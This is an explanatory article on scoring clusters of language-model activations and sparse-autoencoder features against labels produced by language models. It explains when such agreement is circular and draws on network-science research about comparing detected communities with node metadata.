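# Scoring clusters of a neural network's internals against language-model labels, and telling when the agreement is circular

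## What is clustered, what labels it, and what agreement is meant to show

Clustering divides a set of items into groups by similarity, with no categories given in advance. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, cluster the numbers a network computes, hoping the groups will match something a person can recognise, such as a topic, a language, an emotion or a way of solving a problem. A clustering algorithm returns groups whether or not they match anything, so the researchers need a test. One test is to have a language model read the same items and put each into a category, then measure how well the categories and groups agree. Network scientists run a similar test when they compare communities found from links alone with recorded attributes of the members. No single published protocol covers the whole procedure for neural networks. The parts of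 the procedure come from work on sparse autoencoders, cluster analysis and language models as annotators.

### Activations and features

A language model splits the sentence "High winds stopped the Oban ferry on Tuesday" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, each list has 4,096 numbers. The activation for "Tuesday" also depends on the words before it, so the same word in a recipe would have a different activation.

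Researchers often rewrite activations in a longer but mostly empty form, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a few features out of many. In the notation of Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, an SAE turns an activation *x* into feature strengths *F(x)* and then back into an approximation of *x*:

$$F(x) = \tau\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\,F(x)+b_d$$

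The matrices and offsets are learned, and the function τ sets most entries of *F(x)* to zero. Each entry gives the strength of one feature. The matching column of *W_d*, called the feature's decoder vector, is the direction that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation. A feature is active, or "fires", when its entry is above zero. For "Tuesday" in the ferry sentence, the active features might include one for days of the week, one for Scottish places and one for disrupted travel.

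### Grouping inputs and grouping features

In the simpler case, the items to be clustered are inputs, such as sentences, passages or worked solutions, each with one vector. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, took 36,308 Reddit comments, asked seven language models which emotion each comment expressed, and kept the activation at the last position of the prompt. They then ran k-means on these activations. In k-means, the researcher picks a number *k*, and the computer places *k* centres, assigns every vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned vectors, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The output is a partition, meaning that each item belongs to exactly one group. K-means returns *k* groups for any *k* the researcher picks, even from random noise. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic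 Interpretability* (2026) describes an alternative that does not fix the number of groups in advance. An activation joins the nearest stored example if it lies within a set distance, and otherwise becomes a stored example itself.

The items can also be the SAE's tens of thousands of features, so that each group contains features rather than texts. One reason to cluster features is that a single concept is often spread over many of them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues showed in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) that concepts with a continuous range, such as age or temperature, lie along curves in the space of activations, and that an SAE may cover such a curve with many features that each respond to one stretch of it. Someone who inspects only one of these features may misinterpret it or find no meaning in it.

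Two features are commonly called similar if their decoder vectors point in nearly the same direction, or if they fire on the same texts. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) clustered about 16,000 features of Google's small model Gemma 2 2B each way. For the second, they counted two features as occurring together when both fired in the same 256-token block, across 50,000 documents. The two clusterings agreed more than clusterings with shuffled labels did, by 954 standard deviations. The agreement is therefore real, but it could still be weak, because with so many features even weak agreement would lie far outside chance.

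### One feature clustering, step by step

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict what a model would learn from a preference dataset before anyone trained on it. Such a dataset is a collection of prompts, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. Their SAE had about 65,000 features and took its input from Llama-3.1-8B at layer 24 according to the main text, or layer 20 according to the appendix. They needed groups of features because individual features would have split a behaviour such as refusing a request into many narrow pieces.

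They first reduced each feature to a yes-or-no record: for each sample in the SAE's training corpus, did the feature fire? For every pair of features *g* and *h* they then computed the mutual information of the two records, which is how much knowing one tells about the other. The entropy *H* of a record is the uncertainty in it before one knows anything else. If its possible states take up shares *q₁*, *q₂* and so on of the samples, then *H* = −Σ *qᵢ* log *qᵢ*. One feature has two states, firing and silent, and a pair of features has four. Mutual information is the amount by which the two separate entropies together exceed the entropy of the pair, *H_gh*, and the team divided it by the geometric mean of the separate entropies:

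$$I(g,h)=H_g+H_h-H_{gh}, \qquad I_{\text{norm}}(g,h)=\frac{I(g,h)}{\sqrt{H_g H_h}}$$

The division keeps frequent features from scoring high merely because their records have more uncertainty to share.

Suppose two features each fire on 100 of 1,000 samples. If they are independent, they coincide on about 10 samples and score 0. If they coincide on 60, they score 0.29. If they never coincide, they score 0.03, slightly above zero because when one fires, the other can't. The measure therefore gives high scores to features that often fire together and scores close to 0 to features that take turns. Whether two features fire together depends on the size of a sample. A feature for Monday and a feature for Tuesday seldom fire on the same token, but both fire if the sample is a whole ferry timetable.

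Next, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues kept the top 1% of pairs as the links of a graph, weighted by score. Some 65,000 features make about 2.1 billion pairs, so if every feature took part, the graph had roughly 21 million links, and each feature was linked to about 650 others on average. They then ran the Leiden algorithm to find communities, which are sets of nodes with many links among themselves and comparatively few to the rest. Leiden moves single nodes between communities while that improves a quality score, refines the result, merges each community into one node, and repeats the process on the smaller graph. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, designed it to replace the Louvain algorithm, which in their experiments left up to 16% of communities in disconnected pieces. They proved that Leiden's communities are always connected. Leiden doesn't need the number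 of communities to be set beforehand, but the 1% cutoff and the algorithm's settings affect it.

Finally, the team discarded communities of fewer than four features, which left 814 clusters. Features without a cluster went into a leftover bin that was excluded from the later analysis. The 814 clusters therefore partition only the remaining features, and any agreement score computed on them covers only those features.

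The same team also clustered inputs. They scored each preference pair on all 814 feature clusters, set aside the pairs with almost no activity, and used a form of k-means to sort the remaining 246,849 pairs into 512 groups. "The clusters" in a single study can thus mean groups of features or groups of inputs. A labeller can read the text of a preference pair directly, but can judge a feature only from passages on which it fires, so the network's activations have already selected what the labeller reads.

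### Judging a partition from inside and from outside

Internal validation uses only the vectors and the partition. The silhouette, a common measure of compactness, compares an item's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and high values mean tight, well-separated groups. A stability check reruns the clustering from different random starts and tests whether the same groups come back. External validation compares the partition with labels that played no part in making it.

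Silhouette and agreement with the labels can favour different partitions of the same data. Iyer and colleagues found the highest silhouette at two clusters in all seven models. Human annotators had sorted the comments into 27 emotions plus neutral, and agreement with those categories came close to its peak only at 13 to 17 clusters. Even at its best, agreement was between 0.171 and 0.213, on a scale where chance gives about 0 and identical partitions give 1.

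Clusters can also pass an internal test but match the obvious labels poorly. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, had eight models solve mathematics problems from five sources and clustered measurements of the activations and gradients along each solution. In all 40 combinations of model and source, the clusters had a higher silhouette score than 200 random partitions with the same group sizes. But their agreement with the sources' topic labels was 0.10 on the adjusted Rand index, another score where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

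### The language model as labeller

External validation needs labels, and most text has none. One person spending thirty seconds on each of the 246,849 preference pairs would need about 2,060 hours, roughly a working year, to label them all, and would have to start over if the list of categories changed. A language model can label them in far less time. Goudarzi and colleagues said they used two language models as judges because labels are expensive at scale, and *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026) likewise presents language models as annotators that spare researchers the cost of manual work.

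A second attraction is that the labels come from a different method than the clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines a claim that language models' metaphors about time fall into two clusters. Its first three findings rest on embeddings, vectors that summarise a text, so a flaw in the embeddings could distort all three. For a fourth check, which used no embeddings, a language model read 750 responses and noted what each compared time to. One comparison dominated, followed by a long tail of others, which fits the embedding-based evidence against two clusters.

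An agreement score requires the labeller to assign each item a category from its text without seeing the partition. Many studies use language models differently. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues showed a model 50 prompts from each of their 512 groups and had it write a title and description, which served only to help users navigate. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) has a model sort sentences using the clusters' own titles, and counts its success towards the quality of the clustering. Goudarzi and colleagues gave their judges a summary of each cluster's composition and the main labels of its neighbours. Such designs test whether a cluster is recognisable after it has been pointed out. This is useful to know, but it is easier to get a coherent description after the fact than a match with categories assigned blind.

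The researcher's claim is about a target attribute, such as the emotion a comment expresses. The language model's label is a guess at that attribute, even when the labelling is blind.

### Four claims that rest on agreement

Researchers use agreement between clusters and labels to support at least four claims, and the claims need different amounts of evidence.

- (a) The clusters sort inputs by an attribute. Iyer and colleagues made a claim of this kind when they matched their two-cluster partitions with positive and negative emotion and got a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 78 to 84%.
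- (b) The network represents the attribute beyond what surface wording gives. Here the score needs a comparison with clusters made from the words alone. When Goudarzi and colleagues clustered the text of the solutions by word statistics, agreement with topic rose to 0.38, against 0.10 for the activations. A researcher who had seen only the 0.10 might have taken it for a sign that the network adds some grasp of topic to the wording.
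- (c) The clusters are units the network uses. This is a causal claim: changing whatever distinguishes a cluster should change what the network does. Goudarzi and colleagues went part of the way by requesting different methods for the same problem, and in 60 to 96% of problems, depending on the model, the solutions landed in more than one cluster. But a new request also changes the text the model writes, and the clusters may simply follow the text. The authors themselves call this evidence prompt-based rather than mechanistic.
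- (d) One clustering method is better than another. Bolik and colleagues compared clusters of words made from sets of active SAE features with clusters made from the original activations, and scored both against human categories such as "bird". The SAE version's best score was often the lower of the two. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, argued for their own way of grouping features with an "alphabetic purity" of 0.516, against 0.000 for grouping by decoder vectors.

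Claim (a) can hold while (b) and (c) both fail. For example, grouping news reports by how often the word "ferry" occurs would sort them quite well by topic without using a neural network.

### Circular agreement

Agreement between clusters and labels is circular with respect to a claim if something else they share would produce it even if the claim were false. Suppose a researcher claims that a network's clusters sort customer emails by anger, but they actually sort them by length, and the labeller tends to call long emails angry. The clusters and labels will agree, and they would agree just as well if the network's activations contained no information about anger.

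Both halves of that example are plausible. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* reports that when unsupervised methods search a model's activations for what it knows, they seem to pick up whatever property is most prominent there. The labeller is itself a language model, often trained on much the same text as the network under study. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that two models may agree because they reason independently, because both have seen the same benchmark, or because they picked up common habits from shared training, and that agreement alone does not distinguish these cases.

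Circularity is relative to a claim because the same score can be sound evidence for (a) and circular for (b). For example, in a collection of passages on chemistry and law, "molar" might occur only in the chemistry passages and "plaintiff" only in the law passages. Suppose the network's clusters and the labeller both follow this vocabulary, and the labeller labels every topic correctly. The agreement supports claim (a), since clusters that cut across the topics would have disagreed with the correct labels. But it is circular for claim (b), because clustering the passages by word counts alone would score as high, so the agreement would appear even if the network represented nothing beyond the wording.

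A similar problem affects comparisons between methods. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues build graphs of which tokens occur together near a feature's strong activations, and the families they hoped to recover, such as punctuation-heavy or code-like patterns, are also largely patterns of tokens. A method that uses tokens therefore probably starts with an advantage over one that uses decoder vectors, regardless of which groups the features better in other respects.

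A researcher can also make a test circular by the way they form the groups. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues tested whether the preferred answers in a group of preference pairs showed certain features more than the rejected ones. They grouped the pairs by the total activity in both answers, which is the same whichever answer was preferred. If they had grouped them by the difference between preferred and rejected answers, the test would have recovered the rule used to form the groups.

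## What network science learned from scoring communities against node attributes

Network scientists compared communities found from links alone with recorded attributes, such as a person's employer or a product's category, well before interpretability researchers scored clusters against labels. They call these attributes metadata, and often "ground truth", as though the algorithm should have recovered them. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026), a study of a large library of computer-checked mathematics, makes the usual comparison between communities found by the Louvain algorithm and the library's own naming scheme. It measures agreement with the adjusted Rand index and normalized mutual information (NMI), which is 0 for independent partitions and 1 for identical ones.

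### A poor match on large networks

For years researchers tested new community-detection algorithms on the same few small networks, where communities and attributes matched well. Hric, Darst and Fortunato (2014), in *Community detection in networks*, checked whether they also matched in other networks. They ran 11 algorithms on 15 real datasets and one artificial network with communities built in. Four of the real datasets were the usual small ones: a karate club, college football teams, books about politics and political blogs. Most of the others were far larger, and the largest covered 5.2 million users of the blogging site LiveJournal. The groups recorded in these other datasets included email domains, publication venues, product categories and groups that users had joined.

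Hric and colleagues scored the algorithms generously. If an algorithm returned partitions at several levels of detail, they kept the best score. They left out nodes that lacked either a community or a recorded group. They also split any recorded group with disconnected members into its connected pieces, because no algorithm that works from links could have joined those pieces.

NMI was highest on the artificial network and fairly high on the four small ones. On the large networks it rarely exceeded 0.3, and on some it was below 0.1. The exception was Amazon's network of products bought together, whose categories have many levels, some of which the algorithms could partly recover. NMI depended more on the network than on the algorithm, and no algorithm did particularly well on any large dataset.

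A few groups could match well even when the overall score was low, so Hric and colleagues also scored each recorded group separately. They found the community most similar to each group, measuring similarity as the number of shared members divided by the number of members in either. For communities found with Louvain, the average best match was 0.95 for the football conferences, 0.57 for email domains, 0.12 for groups on the photo site Flickr and 0.00 for groups on the social network Orkut.

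Scoring each label by its best-matching community favours algorithms that return many communities. For example, an algorithm called LinkCommunities returned many communities on a network of internet operators grouped by country. The average country had a best match of 0.55, but the average community had a best match of only 0.02. Similarly, a researcher who looks for the best of 814 feature clusters for each label will find some matches that look good even if most of the clusters resemble no label.

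Hric and colleagues used the internet network to check whether the algorithms had simply failed to find the partitions they were designed to find. They compared partitions by modularity, the quantity that Louvain tries to maximise, which is high when more links fall inside groups than expected from the number of links each node has. Grouping the nodes by country gave a modularity of 0.38, while Louvain's best partition reached 0.52, so there was no reason to expect a more thorough search for high modularity to end at the countries. The team suggested that either link density is the wrong criterion for such groups or links alone don't contain enough information to recover them. They also acknowledged that using the direction and weight of links, which they had ignored so that all 11 algorithms could run, might improve the match.

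### Four reasons for a poor match

Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, argued that a poor match has at least four possible causes:

- The attribute is irrelevant to the links. Bad records can have this effect: one widely used version of the football network carried conference assignments from a different season.
- The attribute and the communities reflect different aspects of the network's structure.
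- The network has no communities, or so few links that no algorithm could detect them.
- The algorithm did badly.

Most researchers had assumed the last explanation without first considering the others. If they also left out attributes that no algorithm recovered, published results would overstate how closely attributes match communities.

A researcher evaluating a community-detection algorithm needs the distance between the detected communities, *C*, and the grouping that actually shaped the links, *T*, but can only measure the distance between *C* and the recorded attribute, *M*. An algorithm that found *T* exactly would still score badly if *M* were something else. The score depends on both the quality of the algorithm and the relevance of the attribute, and can't separate them. This problem disappears for artificial networks, because whoever made them knows *T*.

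In the karate club network, how well a partition agrees with an attribute depends on which attribute is chosen. The anthropologist Wayne Zachary recorded the social ties of the club's 34 members, and the club later split into two factions after a dispute. Peel and colleagues scored many two-group partitions of the network with a stochastic blockmodel, in which the chance of a link between two people depends only on their groups. Two quite different kinds of partition scored well. One nearly reproduces the factions, and the other, which scored higher, separates well-connected leaders from followers. The faction partition scores higher under the degree-corrected blockmodel, a variant that allows for some people having more ties than others.

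Anyone who treats the factions as the right answer will conclude that the degree-corrected model is better. If Zachary had instead recorded who the club's four officers were, the plain model might have scored better on the same network. A method can therefore win because the labels happen to suit it, which bears directly on claim (d) of the previous section, that one clustering method is better than another.

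Even a mismatch of one node can be informative. Most algorithms put one club member in the president's faction, which correctly reflects his ties. He joined the other faction because he was weeks away from his black belt exam and would have had to start again as a novice if he had followed the president.

A good match can also mislead. In a network of American political blogs, communities closely match the liberal and conservative labels, and researchers took recovering those two groups as a sign that a method worked. Later analyses found that dividing both groups further describes the network better. Peel and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the subgroups partly because the two-party story was so appealing.

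### What the two theorems rule out

Peel and colleagues proved that a network alone never determines the grouping behind it. A process that puts all nodes in one group and forms links at random could produce any network, though usually with a tiny probability. A process that puts each node in its own group and specifies exactly how many links run between each pair of groups would produce the same network with certainty. Since at least two groupings could lie behind any network, finding the true one requires some knowledge of how the links formed.

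The theorem doesn't imply that all partitions are equally plausible, and nobody would want either of the extreme ones as an answer. The karate club is a more persuasive example because a sociologist might reasonably want either of its two partitions.

Their other theorem is a No Free Lunch theorem, adapted from one that David Wolpert proved for supervised learning in 1996. Every community detection method has the same average accuracy over all possible problems, as measured by adjusted mutual information (AMI), a score that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. A method that does better on some problems must therefore do worse on others. The proof also covers clustering vectors, including activations.

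In *An Exact No Free Lunch Theorem for Community Detection*, McCarthy, Chen and Ebner (2019) showed that adjusted mutual information (AMI) slightly favors always guessing that all nodes form one group, or always guessing that each node is its own group. This happens because AMI normally computes chance agreement over partitions with the same group sizes. The advantage is one divided by the number of possible partitions, which is 0.2 for three nodes and less than 0.00001 for ten. They removed it by computing chance agreement over all partitions while holding the true one fixed, a correction they concede is arguably pedantic.

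The more serious limit is that the theorem averages over all possible problems with equal weight, including many where the true grouping looks like a random assignment that no one would care to recover. Researchers study a small and unusual selection of problems, and one method may well be best on those. For instance, a method could be the best available for sorting a language model's activations by topic. The theorem only rules out concluding from this that it is the best clustering method in general.

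### Testing an attribute without detecting communities

Peel and colleagues offer two tests that help distinguish between possible explanations for a low score. The first checks whether the attribute is relevant to the links at all, and the second checks whether it reflects a different aspect of the network's structure than the communities do.

The blockmodel entropy significance test, which checks relevance, involves no community detection. It starts by dividing the nodes according to the attribute. For each pair of groups *r* and *s*, one computes the share ω_rs of possible links that exist. The entropy is then the number of bits it takes to record the network once these shares are known. Leaving out links from a node to itself, it is

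$$H=\sum_{r\le s}N_{rs}\,h(\omega_{rs}),\qquad h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where *N_rs* is the number of possible links between the two groups, or within the group if *r* and *s* are the same. Shares close to 0 or 1 cost few bits, so the entropy is low if the attribute is a good guide to who is linked to whom. Next, one shuffles the attribute values among the nodes many times and recomputes the entropy each time. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles that give an entropy as low as the real one, or lower.

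Suppose six people work in two offices of three. Everyone is friends with everyone in their own office, and there is one friendship between the offices. Recording the friendships within offices takes no bits, since all of them exist. Recording which one of the nine possible friendships between offices exists takes 4.5 bits. With any of the nine other ways to split the six people into threes, recording the friendships takes 14.4 bits. The offices therefore describe this network extremely well, but the p-value is 0.1, because one in ten random shuffles of the office labels recreates the original split. In a large network, even a weak relation can give a tiny p-value. Peel and colleagues therefore warn that the p-value doesn't measure the strength of a relation.

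On artificial networks of 1,000 nodes, the test could detect a relevant attribute even when the communities were too weak for any algorithm to find from the links. An attribute can therefore be related to a network's structure even if no clustering would recover it.

Peel and colleagues then applied the test to 71 lawyers in one firm, using separate networks for friendship, shared cases and advice, and five attributes for each lawyer. The p-values under the plain blockmodel were as follows.

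| Attribute | Friendship | Shared cases | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status (partner or associate) | < 0.000001 | < 0.001 | < 0.000001 |
| Gender | 0.034 | 0.094 | 0.010 |
| Office | < 0.000001 | < 0.000001 | < 0.000001 |
| Practice (corporate or litigation) | 0.033 | < 0.000001 | < 0.000001 |
| Law school | 0.134 | 0.922 | 0.205 |

Status, office and practice are each related to all three networks, so picking one as the ground truth would be arbitrary. Peel and colleagues describe all five attributes as relevant, but the results for law school don't support this. Its p-values fall below 0.05 under only one of the four models they tried, and then only for friendship (0.014) and advice (0.046). Whether an attribute counts as relevant therefore depends partly on the model of the network. For example, gender's p-value for advice is 0.010 under the plain blockmodel and 0.205 under a degree-corrected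 one.

The malaria results are mostly negative. Nine networks were built by comparing 307 genes that help the parasite evade the immune system, each network using a different location within the genes. Knowing which of seven parasites a gene came from hardly helped to describe any of the networks. Eight of the nine p-values were between 0.064 and 0.588. The ninth was 0.020, but if the nine tests were independent, at least one result that low would turn up by chance about 17% of the time. Two other ways of classifying the same genes gave p-values below 0.00001 on these networks. This makes the negative result much more convincing, because it shows that the networks had structure the test could detect.

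### Moving from the attribute to the best partition

An attribute can pass this test and still differ from the detected communities. To find out why, Peel and colleagues extend the blockmodel into what they call the neoSBM. Each node either keeps its attribute value as its group or is free to join whichever group best fits the links. Freeing a node has a cost. The model maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{neo}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SBM}}+q\,\psi(\theta),\qquad \psi(\theta)=\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$$

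where the first term is the blockmodel's log likelihood, a measure of how well the groups fit the links, and *q* is the number of free nodes. When θ is close to 0, ψ is strongly negative and nearly every node keeps its attribute value. As θ rises, more nodes become free, and the partition moves from the attribute towards the blockmodel's best partition.

The researcher tracks how the fit improves as the model moves from the attribute's partition to the best-fitting one. A steady rise means that the model is refining the attribute, so the two partitions reflect the same aspect of the network's structure. If the fit stays flat for a long stretch and then jumps, the model has switched from one good partition to another. On the karate club network, the plain blockmodel first moves one member out of its faction, and later jumps to a split between leaders and followers. The degree-corrected model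 only moves one member.

In the law firm's friendship network, the path from law school rises to the best partition without stopping, while the path from office passes through another good partition first. Peel and colleagues conclude that law school is closer to the large-scale organisation of the network. But law school's p-value in the entropy test was 0.134 on this network, while office's was below 0.000001. A partition that has little to do with the links could also have a smooth path, because there may be no good partition nearby to get stuck at. It seems safer to look at the path only for attributes that have passed the entropy test.

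### When people read the attribute from text

In all these cases the attribute was already on record. A language-model labeller has to infer it from text, as human readers have done in some network studies. Conover, Ratkiewicz and colleagues (2011), in *Political Polarization on Twitter*, collected 252,300 political tweets from the six weeks before the 2010 US midterm elections. They built one network from retweets and another from mentions, in which users name or reply to each other. They split each network into two clusters using only its links, then labelled 1,000 random users who appeared in both networks as left, right or undecidable, based only on their tweets.

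One author labelled all 1,000 users, and an outside judge also labelled 200 of them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect), was high for left (0.80) and right (0.82) but only 0.42 for undecidable. A second author therefore labelled all the users too, and a user got a political label if either author could determine one.

In the retweet network, one cluster was 93.4% right-leaning and the other 80.1% left-leaning. In the mention network, a single cluster held more than 97% of users and was mixed, at 52.2% right and 39.5% left. This contrast is the best part of the evidence because it shows that the labels don't agree with just any clustering. The same labels for the same people matched the retweet clusters but not the mention clusters.

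The labels and the retweet clusters still share a source. Retweeting conservative accounts links a user to them and also puts conservative text among the user's own tweets. Conover and colleagues do not describe removing retweets from what the annotators read, or hiding each user's cluster from them. Some of the 93.4% could therefore come from annotators reading the same retweets that placed the user in the cluster.

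*Echo-chambers and Idea Labs* (2024) uses no human labels. It clusters tweets by measurements of their text, finds communities in the network of replies, and compares the clusters with the communities using mutual information. The text alone partly predicted the community. Here too, the text and the links come from the same messages, since each reply is both text and a link.

### Naming communities and validating them

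Researchers also commonly use text to learn what a community is about after an algorithm has found it. *Interest communities and flow roles in directed networks* (2013) made word clouds from the Twitter biographies of each community's members and advised using the clouds with care, because biographies contain little text. *Community detection and role identification in directed networks* (2015) used the most frequent words in profiles to identify groups of healthcare professionals, political activists and data enthusiasts in a debate about British medical records.

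Language models are now used to label communities. In *Learning Multi-Order Block Structure in Higher-Order Networks*, Nakajima, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) grouped high school students by who met whom face to face. For each community, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the school classes of its most typical members and asked for a label, telling it to reuse a class's name if that class dominated. Their figure shows communities named after classes next to the classes themselves, but the names match because of that instruction. The evidence that communities follow classes is in the figure's numbers, which give each class's average membership in each community and don't depend on the names. Nakajima and colleagues present the labels as a practical way to make communities readable. In three of the set-ups in *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (2026), language models that describe groups of research papers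 likewise receive each paper's Louvain cluster as part of their input.

A name chosen after seeing a community's members is bound to fit them, so it can't validate the community the way a label assigned without knowledge of the communities can.

People who match communities to categories by eye face a milder form of the problem. *A Graph Approach to the Academic Publishing Network* (2026) found 11,289 communities among 96,414 authors using only co-authorship data, and profiled the ten largest, which corresponded to real research fields at one university. The study calls this agreement non-trivial because the algorithm had no information about the university's organisation. That is fair, but whoever matched profiles to fields had already seen the communities, and without a score it is hard to say how much better these communities fit the fields than other groups of co-authors would.

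*How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution* (2026) labels German political accounts on Twitter by their community. It picks a few accounts that are especially active on party keywords, runs Louvain on the retweets, and tags each community left-wing or right-wing according to which of these accounts it mostly contains. This gives every user a political label for later modelling with little effort. But scoring the communities against those labels would show each one to be perfectly uniform, whatever its members believed.

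### From networks to activations

Peel and colleagues' main argument applies unchanged to activations, because it requires only a partition, an attribute and an unknown true grouping. Their tests need small adaptations because activations have no links. One can replace the entropy with the total squared distance between each activation and the average of its label group, then shuffle the labels and recompute it. This checks, before any clustering, whether the labels are related to the activations. Peel and colleagues also note that tracing the path from the attribute to the best partition works for any method that optimises a single overall score, so it can be used with k-means.

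The separation between links and attributes doesn't transfer to neural networks. In a typical network study, the two come from different records. Amazon, for example, assigns a book to the cookbook category, and customers decide what to buy with it. *Hierarchical community detection via rank-2 symmetric nonnegative matrix factorization* points out that purchases can never change a product's category, and concludes that algorithms shouldn't be expected to recover categories fully from links. This separation helps explain the low scores, but it also makes a high score informative. Unless the score is a fluke, customers' purchases must be related to the categories.

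The network under study computes its activations from the same text that the labeller reads, so we should expect some agreement between clusters and labels for almost any attribute that shows in the wording, length or layout. A shuffle test can't identify which attribute produced the agreement. In the earlier example of customer emails, the clusters follow length and the labeller tends to call long emails angry. Shuffling the labels breaks their connection with both length and anger, so a researcher can't tell from a low p-value which of the two produced the score.

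Having human annotators label the same texts would not restore the separation between the labels and the data being clustered. An attribute from another source, such as the website where a text appeared, is closer to what a network study uses, although websites also differ in layout.

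## Setting up the clustering and the labelling so that neither informs the other

No design can remove the agreement that comes from giving the network and the labeller the same text, but a researcher can keep the clusters and the labels from influencing each other. Ordinary decisions, such as which passages to show the labeller or how many clusters to use, can let information pass between the clusters and the labels.

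### Double dipping

Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain recordings and call it double dipping. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* quotes a 2009 definition by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, "the use of the same data for selection and selective analysis". *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of a treatment that leaves the average firing rate of a group of neurons unchanged. When the researchers split the neurons by how active they were before the treatment, they find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones less so. This would happen even if the treatment did nothing, because a neuron that was unusually quiet by chance in the first measurement will probably be less quiet in the second.

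*Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* simulated 160 samples of pure noise, 80 in each of two classes, with 20,000 measurements per sample. No classifier could truly do better than 50%. Yet a classifier scored 91% on its test samples when it used measurements chosen because their averages differed between the classes across all 160 samples, including the test samples. When the measurements were chosen using only the training samples, accuracy fell to between 45 and 56%.

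Kriegeskorte and colleagues noted that using data twice invalidates a test only if the test statistic depends on the selection criterion even when there is no real effect. *Neural representations of situations and mental states* describes a harmless case. The study kept only the brain measurements that were reliable, which would have biased any attempt to classify situations from those same measurements, but its result depended on separate ratings that had played no part in the selection. Similarly, a researcher may reuse the activations to form the clusters, and the texts to form the labels, as often as they like, provided that no choice on one side depends on the other.

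Keeping the clustering and the labelling separate doesn't prevent every circular result. In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) discusses analyses that present existing knowledge as new discovery, and estimates that this problem has affected more than 3,000 studies in a decade. Clusters that merely follow vocabulary would have the same problem, even if the labeller were carefully blinded.

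### Tokens, passages and documents

Tokens from the same passage have related activations, and if the labeller labels whole passages, they all get the same label. Treating the 8,000 tokens in forty 200-token passages as independent items is therefore what statisticians call pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

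Suppose 20 of the 40 passages are about law and 20 about chemistry, and a clustering puts 20 whole passages in each of two clusters. The first cluster holds 12 law passages and 8 chemistry passages. If the clusters were unrelated to topic, a split at least this uneven would happen 34% of the time, so it is no evidence that the clusters track topic. But the same cluster holds 2,400 law tokens, where chance would give 2,000. If the 8,000 tokens were independent, that gap would be 18 standard deviations.

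The simplest remedy is to use one vector per passage. A researcher who needs one vector per token can instead keep each passage's tokens together when shuffling labels to find the chance level of agreement. Passages from the same document should also stay together.

The choice of item also determines how much text the labeller should read. In the language models discussed here, the activation at a token reflects only that token and the text before it. If a researcher stores the activation at the 50th token but shows the labeller all 200, the labeller may pick a category from later words that the activation couldn't reflect. This mismatch usually lowers the agreement score. Showing the labeller only the first 50 tokens removes it.

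### Features that share their passages

Features need more care, because a labeller can't read a feature directly. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) describe and criticise the usual practice, in which a language model reads the passages on which a feature fires most strongly and infers a meaning. Suppose a researcher clusters features by how often they fire together, as Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues did, and then labels each feature from its top ten passages. Features in the same cluster fire on the same passages, so the labeller reads nearly the same text for each.

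If two features share eight of their top ten passages, and six of those eight are about shipping, then shipping has a majority in both lists and both features are labelled "shipping", whatever the remaining passages contain. Sharing passages also produces agreement when the passages have no common theme. If each passage is equally likely to be about shipping or law, independently of the others, and the labeller picks the more common topic and breaks ties at random, two features get the same label 50% of the time when they share no passages and 77% of the time when they share eight.

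The labels can also agree because of something neither feature responds to. One feature might fire on quotation marks and another on past-tense verbs, and both might fire most in court reports. Clustering features that fire together would put them in one group, and the labeller, after reading ten court reports for each, would call them both "law". This pair would then fully support the false claim that the clusters group features by what they respond to.

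Each passage has to be used to label only one feature. Clustering on one half of the corpus and labelling from the other doesn't help, because features that fire together in the first half will mostly do so in the second, and will share their top passages there as well. A researcher can go through the features in random order and give each its ten strongest passages among those still unused, which takes 10,000 passages for 1,000 features. Later features get weaker passages, so an order that followed the clusters would leave whole clusters with poor evidence.

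Using separate passages for clustering and labelling brings the 77% in the coin-toss example back down to 50%. It doesn't solve the problem with the court reports, since ten other court reports would also suggest "law". A better remedy is to cluster the features by their weights, for example by the direction of their decoder vectors, and label them from text. Comparing two decoder vectors requires no passages, and there is no particular reason for a feature for quotation marks to point the same way as one for past-tense verbs. The separation is still incomplete, because the SAE learned its weights from text. Li, Michaud and colleagues found that clusters based on direction and clusters based on firing together agreed far more than chance would predict.

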